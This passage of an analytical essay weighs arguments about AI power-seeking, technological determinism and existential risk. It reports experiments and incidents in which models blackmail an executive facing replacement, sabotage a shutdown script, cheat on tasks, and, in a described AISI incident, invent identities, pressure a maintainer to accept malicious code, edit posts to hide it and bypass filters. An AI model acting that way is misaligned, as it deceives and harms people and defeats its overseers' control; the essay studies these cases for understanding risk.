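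The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Suppose the left button leads to A, worth 10, and the right button leads to the other three outcomes, worth 1, 2 and 3, so the agent presses the left button. In 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle those numbers among the outcomes, the 10 lands behind the right button. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second, provided the agent can't reach those futures some other way.

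They apply related results to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to one frozen screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will usually avoid dying, even if its rewards look nothing like the game's score. They infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They conjecture that agents who care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

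It is not true by definition that actions leading to more power are optimal more often, even though power means being able to get what you want. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a counterexample. In one small environment, moving north leads to a state with power 3/4 and moving north-east leads to a state with power 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of reward draws. Power is an average, so a few very good results can raise it, while the share of draws measures only how often an action is best.

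### When training favours one outcome

Developers don't draw rewards from a hat. Return to the two buttons, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose training adds a bonus *b* to outcome A. The chance that A is now the best outcome is

*b* + (1 − *b*⁴)/4.

| Bonus for A | A is optimal | Keeping options open is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
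| 1 | 100% | 0% |

A bonus worth a quarter of the range eliminates the tendency to keep options open, and a larger one reverses it. Adding more options doesn't necessarily restore it. Even with a hundred outcomes behind the right button, A is still optimal 51 per cent of the time if the bonus is 0.5.

The theorem still holds. The bonus could have gone to any of four outcomes, three of which are behind the right button, so most shuffles favour that button. But the developers chose where to put the bonus instead of shuffling it at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. They also admit that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else.

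Turner later also became more cautious about assuming that trained systems pursue reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward shapes a system's habits during training but need not become its goal. If so, a theorem about the best way to maximise a reward function may be of little use in predicting what training produces.

### What the theorem doesn't establish

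Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports catastrophic goal pursuit. He points out that it mostly concerns avoiding shutdown. This explains why people couldn't just turn off an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with good intentions, since an agent might want to be in the best position to save the whales.

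In his most inventive objection, engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example of the two buttons, replacing A with 50 kinds of sheep-counting would make the left button optimal for 50 draws in 53. If agents behaved this way, the danger would be easy to fix. But a sensible agent might see that counting 40 sheep is much like counting 41, and treat the whole network as a single outcome. In that case, counting states doesn't predict what agents will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

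This seems right as a criticism of the theorem as a forecast, but the ordinary reason for avoiding shutdown remains, because it never depended on counting. Being switched off would get in the way of an agent trying to finish a job, and offering the agent sheep wouldn't change that.

Thorstad then asks why the shuffled rewards should matter. In his example, a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never likely to have the swapped values, because his upbringing and capacity to learn pushed him away from them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of shuffles that would make him do harm, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. Thorstad suggests that an AI system trained on reasonable data is in a similar position.

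How reassuring this is depends on the training. As evidence, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he asked about infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. But a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it will act. o3 cheated on METR's tasks even though it could say that users wouldn't want it to. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that the known examples of misdirected goals, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, are far smaller in scale than his opponents' argument requires.

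### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom more than Thorstad does, supposing that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He proves that, on this assumption, an agent facing a single choice between any two acts is equally likely to prefer either.

This is consistent with the three-quarters result, because the tendency towards the right button came entirely from the agent's freedom to choose later. If chance picks B, C or D after the agent presses the right button, that button is worth the average of the three rewards. When the distribution is symmetrical, A's reward is higher than that average exactly half the time.

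When there are several acts or stages, Gallow does find that agents with random desires are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve their own desires, and give them more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. The biases he finds can also conflict. Grabbing resources may make more plans possible, but the results are hard to foresee. In a discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in such a case. And an agent that wants milk from the shop as soon as possible has no reason to seek world domination, because that would delay getting the milk.

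Others doubt even the bias towards preserving desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts of promotion can support the thesis's conclusions about danger.

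Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. But the risk can be high even if the biases are weak. He also proves that, in a realistic choice between *n* acts, an agent with random desires has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. If there are four options and one is seizing control, the agent has at least a one in eight chance of choosing it, which is unacceptably high. Any reassurance therefore has to come from training that makes the agent's desires less random.

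Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the thesis. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If an agent with random goals can do everything from one position that it could do from another, and more, it is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position expands this range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may accept some risk to reach it. Staying alive usually increases power in this sense. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

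Real choices rarely look like this, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that we then need to know something about the agent's goals to say which option gives it more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving one in six for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three.

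The exception is an agent that could get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts a lot about a system with a good chance of taking over, but little about one that has many rivals, as powerful people do now. So he and the sceptics disagree partly about the future balance of power, which a theorem about preferences can't settle.

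He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If five friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict starts when they want different things and won't give way. Even then, an agent may hold back. In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's example, a state can seek power without destroying its competitors because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

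*Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, argues against the orthogonality thesis. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one of the few academic papers to oppose the case for existential risk. Müller and Cannon think the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The forecast that AI will surpass people in general relies on a broad sense, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The claim that a superintelligence might pursue paperclips relies on a narrow sense, the ability to find means to a given end. A system with broad intelligence could reconsider whether to make paperclips, and a system with only narrow intelligence may not surpass people in general.

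A reasonable reply is that being able to question a goal isn't the same as giving it up. Someone can find the arguments for vegetarianism convincing and still eat meat. Carlsmith's version also avoids the broad sense of intelligence, since his definition of an APS system doesn't require it. Still, Müller and Cannon have a point against anyone who assumes without argument that a very intelligent system would be relentless.

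### Tests of blackmail and shutdown

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email at a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Anthropic said it had deliberately closed off gentler options and had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

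Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

These results fit the theory, but ambiguous instructions could also explain them. The model had been told to finish the problems, but not whether that or the shutdown took priority. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a sentence making clear that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared. Palisade later reported that some newer models still interfered in some versions of the test, even when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much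 of the original result, but perhaps not all of the later ones.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticises research on AI "scheming" more broadly. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers who were fond of their animals read too much into striking anecdotes. It argues that AI researchers similarly rely on single episodes, lack control conditions and clear hypotheses, and use words like "scheming" that assume a motive nobody has established. The criticism applies well to the blackmail scenario, where a model that had only learned how such stories usually go might behave just like one that wanted to survive. It applies less well to the shutdown tests, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda did use the sort of control the paper asks for, and the behaviour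 stopped when they changed one instruction.

### An accident at AISI

In July 2026, AISI staff were comparing two simulated computer networks that they use to test hacking skills. They ran seven models on the networks, for a total of 122 runs, with open access to the internet and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

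In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour after a security alert drew attention to the agent's traffic.

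The figures imply that Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Neither rate is dependable, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Since these ten runs influenced each other, they provide much less evidence than ten independent runs would.

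This was a modest but recognisable form of power-seeking. The agent had been told to break into a simulated network, and it gathered accounts, false identities and offers of cooperation because they looked useful for that task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence in pursuing the goal. But the agents did not seek power beyond the task, and none tried to break out of the sealed test environment or attack AISI's other systems.

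The set-up also made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to the agent within the intended limits. Impossible tasks had similarly preceded the attack on Hugging Face that same month. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted on Willison's weblog. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American but plans to have METR carry out an independent review.

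Part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to this incident, because nobody wrote a story to tempt these agents and the maintainer was a real person. Their point about controls still applies. To find out what drove the behaviour, AISI would need to run the same task many times in isolation, with and without a legitimate solution, and with and without an instruction not to deceive people. Unless the model thought the volunteer was fictional, the incident also weakens Thorstad's suggestion that moral understanding will restrain such systems, because the model deceived the volunteer even though it could very probably have explained why doing so was wrong.

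### A mechanism with conditions

In its broadest form, the claim that intelligent agents seek power does badly on the four tests. It applies equally to a milk-fetching robot and a would-be conqueror, much as Heidegger's enframing applied to both electricity and the atom bomb. It is also hard to refute. If a system doesn't seek power, a defender can say that power wasn't available or wasn't worth pursuing, or that the system is waiting for a better moment. Ellul's theory was hard to refute for a similar reason.

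The work of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney suggests a narrower claim. A system will tend to seek power if it plans ahead, if its goal extends beyond the present task or the task is very hard to finish honestly, if more power would help and it can get that power without giving up much, and if none of its other goals weighs against doing so. Power-seeking should become rarer when any of these conditions fails. This version passes the test of process. It also passes the test of scope, because it excludes a chess program and most of today's software.

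The remedies for power-seeking follow from the conditions that produce it. Developers can give systems short tasks with clear stopping points, make clear that an order to shut down takes priority, and limit what a system can reach. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to require staff to justify internet access. A developer could also train a system to prefer being switched off, as the bonus for outcome A illustrates. It is unknown how well these measures would work on a system much more capable than Mythos 5.

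Claims about power-seeking have been tested against evidence much less than claims about reward hacking. Nobody has a curve for power-seeking like the one Gao and colleagues tested for over-optimisation, and observation can't test Turner's theorem because it is a mathematical result about ideal agents. The shutdown experiments are a start, since adding a single sentence changed the result. A more demanding experiment would vary whether shutdown would prevent the system from achieving its goal. If models resisted just as often when they had already finished the work, instrumental reasoning wouldn't explain the resistance, and researchers would have to look for its cause in what the models had learned to imitate.

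## From a misbehaving system to a catastrophe: does a general claim about technology return?

The AI agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project failed because the maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's staff stopped the runs within an hour. Such misbehavior would cause a catastrophe only if people built a far more capable system, deployed it widely and failed to correct it in time. Reward hacking and power-seeking don't explain why people would do that. The argument therefore needs premises about companies, armies and governments, and those premises may bring back the old claim that nobody can steer technology.

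Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for existential risk to two claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. We survive if either is false. Scientific obstacles might keep AI weak, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that lead them to spare us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A ban and reliable detection both depend on collective action, so anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely has to explain why people won't manage either.

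### Autonomy and competition

Ellul would answer that technique is autonomous, but he doesn't explain what would happen to a town that refused to build a ring road.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to fill this gap. In a 2015 article, he noted that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" dismissively, and he set out a version he thought worth defending. On his account, military and economic competition limits which uses of technology survive. Groups can choose differently, but a group that adopts something very useful in war or trade gains resources at the others' expense, and the others then have to copy it or shrink. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed with the saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

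Opponents of determinism use the same image. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites Roland's *War and Technology* for the view that people make one decision when they invent something and another when they adopt it. According to Dafoe's article, both sides may be right at different scales. One hospital can refuse a scheduling program this year, but whether hospitals in general can refuse it for thirty years depends on how they compete for money and patients.

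A stated selection process also lets us ask how fast a technology will spread. Suppose 1 per cent of an industry uses a new method, and the users grow 10 per cent a year faster than everyone else. After *t* years, the ratio of users to non-users is

(1/99) × 1.1ᵗ,

which reaches one to one after about 48 years. With an advantage of 50 per cent it takes 11 years, and with an advantage of 1 per cent it takes about 460. A tax that cancelled the advantage would stop the spread altogether. Ellul's theory has no equivalent of that tax.

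Dafoe's account also explains cases that are awkward for Ellul. The Amish can refuse cars because nobody will conquer them for it. Human cloning gives no military advantage, so countries lose little by forgoing it. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they bring an enormous military advantage but only nine states have them. A defender of Dafoe could point to alliances, treaties and the difficulty of getting the materials. These are reasonable answers, but a defender who keeps adding such exceptions after the fact will make the account as hard to test as Ellul's. The account is most useful when someone says beforehand how large a technology's advantage is and what a society would lose by refusing it.

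So a general claim about technology does return, namely that competition will push people to build dangerous systems. Competition drove the adoption of power looms and railways long before AI, so this claim isn't specific to AI. But an argument can rely on a general premise and still be about one technology. A fire inspector who condemns a warehouse relies on the fact that there is oxygen everywhere, but her report is still about that warehouse and the solvents stored in it.

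### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving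 of world output that lasts more than a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to explain the danger to colleagues to persuade them to keep quiet, and each explanation would have spread the secret. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, which Bostrom regards as luck.

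Easy destruction is only one kind of vulnerability in his account. The world would also be vulnerable if powerful states gained by striking first, if millions of people each had a reason to do slight damage that added up to a disaster, or if an invention carried a hidden danger that even a well-coordinated world would have missed.

Bostrom's nearest parallel to competition in AI is a variation on the Manhattan Project. Suppose physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler wouldn't. Bostrom attributes such a disaster to bad incentives instead of bad luck, because leaders who trusted one another would have waited. AI companies could be in a similar position if each would accept a delay but expects its rivals to continue.

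Bostrom's hypothesis is close to Ellul's critique in scope, because he counts organisational techniques, ideologies and institutional designs as technology, which gives the word nearly the range that Ellul gave "technique". The hypothesis is also hard to test, since it sets no date and so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. The condition that "technological development continues" is less neutral than it looks. At present, people invent things in thousands of laboratories with no common authority, which is part of the semi-anarchic condition. A world that had left that condition might develop different technologies.

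Bostrom says he hasn't tried to prove the hypothesis, though he thinks any confidence that it is false would be unreasonable. Unlike Ellul, he says what would prevent the harm. Some of his proposals are modest, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, but general protection against easy mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance in real time. Ellul would have seen this as answering a technical problem with more technique, and he'd have had a point about the drawbacks. But Bostrom doesn't conclude that civilisation is doomed, because people could in principle leave the dangerous condition.

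### Any builder, using present methods

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the more sweeping claim that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. Developers train a system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting preferences to differ from what anyone intended, so a careful company would do no better than a reckless one.

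This claim is about a method, though it sounds like essentialism because it makes no exceptions for good builders. Similarly, hydrogen can burn in any airship, however well the company is run, and the remedy is to use helium or stay on the ground. Heidegger's concept of enframing would apply to the helium airship as well.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI risk make AI's course seem settled and so narrow the choices people consider. They compare one text from each of three camps: MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. They conclude that all three treat the future of AI as predetermined. They quote MIRI's prediction that a misaligned superintelligence "will be able to destroy us".

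Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev also report that MIRI wants an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and that it keeps returning to the idea of an "off switch". It would be odd to ask for an off switch if you believed nobody could stop the machine. MIRI is nearly certain about what would happen *if* somebody built superintelligence, but it can still consistently think that people can decide whether to build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev's political criticism is stronger, since a group that sees only one acceptable policy leaves voters little to discuss.

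A better objection is that the phrase "anything like present methods" protects the claim from counterexamples. If a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, a defender could always say its builders had used a new method. Nobody can test the central claim safely either, so judging it requires earlier evidence, such as whether developers get better or worse at predicting what their systems will do in unfamiliar situations as those systems become more capable. Steady improvement under present methods would count against the book.

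People who reject the book's conclusion often do so at an earlier step. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. He argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us, and doubted that it had any. He now counts his old arguments among those that come to mind first and have well-known replies. He still takes no firm position on the risk, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of one.

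### Who meant it to happen

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask how. They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, companies and other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They present none of these futures as inevitable.

The five categories cover every case only because every killing is either intended or unintended and the list of possible killers is complete. Someone could sort deaths from engineered viruses in almost the same way. The claims about AI are in the stories that illustrate the categories, and readers can judge each story step by step.

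In the story about states, governments let fleets of armed drones guard their borders and write their "red lines" into the software. One violation triggers an automatic attack, which crosses another country's red line and triggers a larger attack. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult, and they look weak to their voters if they try. The drones do what governments told them to, so the disaster requires neither a misspecified goal nor a system that seeks power. Requiring a person to approve each escalation would stop the cycle if that person had enough time and information to refuse.

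Competition drives that story, as Dafoe would expect, while fear drives the story about companies. Robotics firms come to distrust their governments, and fighting spreads after one firm launches an unauthorised attack abroad. Another firm releases a pathogen, planning to bargain with its private vaccine, but the bargaining fails.

The unintentional story most resembles Ellul's critique of technology. In it, companies use language models for correspondence, and then robots become common as helpers and friends. Some countries give robots legal rights, and in a few, robots stand for office. By 2030 they are joining the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food. People protest, but they no longer have economic or political power, and most starve.

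Critch and Tsimerman say that many of the people in this story accept the process as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. That makes belief in determinism one of the causes of the disaster. Legislatures would also have to make several decisions in the story, such as granting robots rights or allowing them to hold office. A country that refused would need some way to withstand competition from countries that agreed. If it had one, the story would be much less convincing, because a country would presumably accept a large loss of income to keep its food supply.

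The paper deliberately leaves out solutions, because every solution gives somebody the power to prevent the killing, and proposing one would mean arguing about who should hold that power. But Gowers reports that Tsimerman, who left mathematical research to work on AI safety after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians can. This suggests that Tsimerman doesn't think AI development is beyond control.

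### Disempowerment without a rebellion

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the closest of these arguments to Ellul's. It describes how people could permanently lose control even if no machine rebels. In Jedlička's summary, AI systems replace workers and then take over economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments run by AI become effective but leave citizens no way to take part. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and people can't reverse the change.

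Ellul would find most of this familiar. Heystee, who thinks society is already out of control, might disagree only about the timing. But the later argument includes a reason why institutions served people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could put pressure on them by withdrawing their labour or money. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that pressure weakens. Ellul never gives such a concrete account of what used to keep technique in check.

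Governments that live on oil revenue offer some evidence about this explanation, because they also depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists have long argued about whether this makes them less democratic. Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the oil was found can survive when the government relies less on taxes. If democracies generally stayed democratic after a windfall, the case for gradual disempowerment would be weaker.

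Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, and an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Jedlička reports that her "perfect storm" combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. The worry is that society becomes too fragile to recover from the next shock.

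Jedlička thinks both accounts remain technologically deterministic. The only feedback they include makes matters worse, and their citizens mostly watch as society declines. He finds this hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. People also act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction of disempowerment could instead provoke the resistance that prevents it.

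Jedlička adds that countries differ, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, while the Chinese state tightly controls AI and what people say about it. Small political decisions can also have lasting effects. In 1846, for example, an Act of Parliament settled which track width British railways would use. He expects a future with many branches, and uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the *prospect* of very advanced AI become strong enough to change its development.

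This is a good criticism of any account that treats the public as spectators. However, Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt and assume security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The dispute is therefore about whether resistance will still work when people need it. The machine-breakers mostly lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on AI use while studios still needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of bargaining power will shrink, so the outcome may depend on whether people build protections before they lose the means to demand them.

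His alternative is also harder to test than the accounts he criticises, because it allows for AI to bring protest, revolution, repression, new laws or a long quiet period followed by sudden unrest. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out when each mechanism would be decisive. He also accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, so his argument lowers confidence in a smooth decline but doesn't rule out disempowerment.

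### What peer-reviewed papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) find a similar gap across a much larger literature. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and, after screening the results, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found bold claims with little support, and many comparisons that treated AI as a rival to humans. Some papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Few considered infrastructure, the power of large technology companies, politics, or people's ability to act.

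Their finding matters because a catastrophe needs data centres, electricity, customers and permission. An argument that starts with a superintelligence already loose skips every stage at which somebody could have refused. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how people build AI into society now.

The review doesn't show that the best arguments make the same mistake. It covers only peer-reviewed papers, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They also searched too early to include "Gradual Disempowerment", which is largely about politics and the economy. Carlsmith gives deployment and correction their own premises and doesn't require a conscious machine. But the review does show that an author who leaves these premises out has assumed the hardest part of the argument.

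*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, a 2025 journal article, makes a blunter objection in its title. If artificial general intelligence is an illusion, regulators who prepare for it are wasting time they should spend on real problems. This would be a serious objection to a forecast that depended on machines matching people at everything, but Carlsmith's definition requires only planning, an understanding of power and superior skill at some tasks that confer it. People could try to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face without first deciding whether they were generally intelligent. Whether such preparation is a distraction also depends partly on how much money and attention each policy takes from other problems. Monitoring AI agents and restricting their access, for instance, protects people from ordinary break-ins as well as from anything worse.

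### The pauses of 2026

If development can't be steered, we would expect companies to be unable to stop it, even briefly, when stopping is costly. But OpenAI stopped twice in 2026, although its rival Anthropic had already given up a promise to pause.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy for deciding which AI systems are safe to develop. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what Dafoe's theory predicts, because the company made its caution depend on its position in the race.

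OpenAI's behaviour over the summer is harder to fit. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. But on 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of risk in cybersecurity, and only two days later it began releasing the model, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted.

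A second pause followed within weeks. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need confidence in additional safeguards.

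OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions refute the strongest form of determinism, which holds that nobody can interrupt technical development. They also look like the negative feedback that Jedlička found missing from the gradual accounts, although companies supplied it more directly than protesters did. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe. The August pause was short, and competition can favour a delay because neither customers nor regulators will want an agent that breaks into other people's computers, so a company that holds back a faulty product may only be protecting its business.

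The industry's leaders seem to think they need one another's cooperation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Development continued elsewhere. The next day, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4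 Argon as its new frontier model*.

The premise that competition overrides caution would face a harder test if OpenAI withheld a model for many months while a rival sold an equally capable one and took its customers. The premise would look much weaker if OpenAI still didn't release the model, or if governments made the rival withdraw its model too. If OpenAI released the model without the safeguards it had said were necessary, that would support Dafoe's account, because the opposite result would have counted against it.

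## What a p(doom) figure states and how surveys obtain it

Between OpenAI's two pauses, AI researchers began arguing in public about the chance that their own work will kill everyone. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could do so "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, backed him up with a number. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

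NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent didn't seem unreasonable to him. But he told CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). These views are compatible, because a guess can be reasonable even when nobody knows how to make a better one. It is less clear exactly what he and Hubinger are guessing about.

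### From forum shorthand to headline

"P(doom)" uses the notation of probability theory. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. It remained shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. Journalists then started asking well-known people for their figures. The answers range from less than 0.01 per cent, from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, to more than 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

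People who give a p(doom) often haven't defined "doom", as a mathematician would define A before writing P(A). Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In an interview for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares makes clear that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying".

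That same week, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026). People could survive such a loss, perhaps for a long time, but the article's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presents his statement as support for a warning about extinction.

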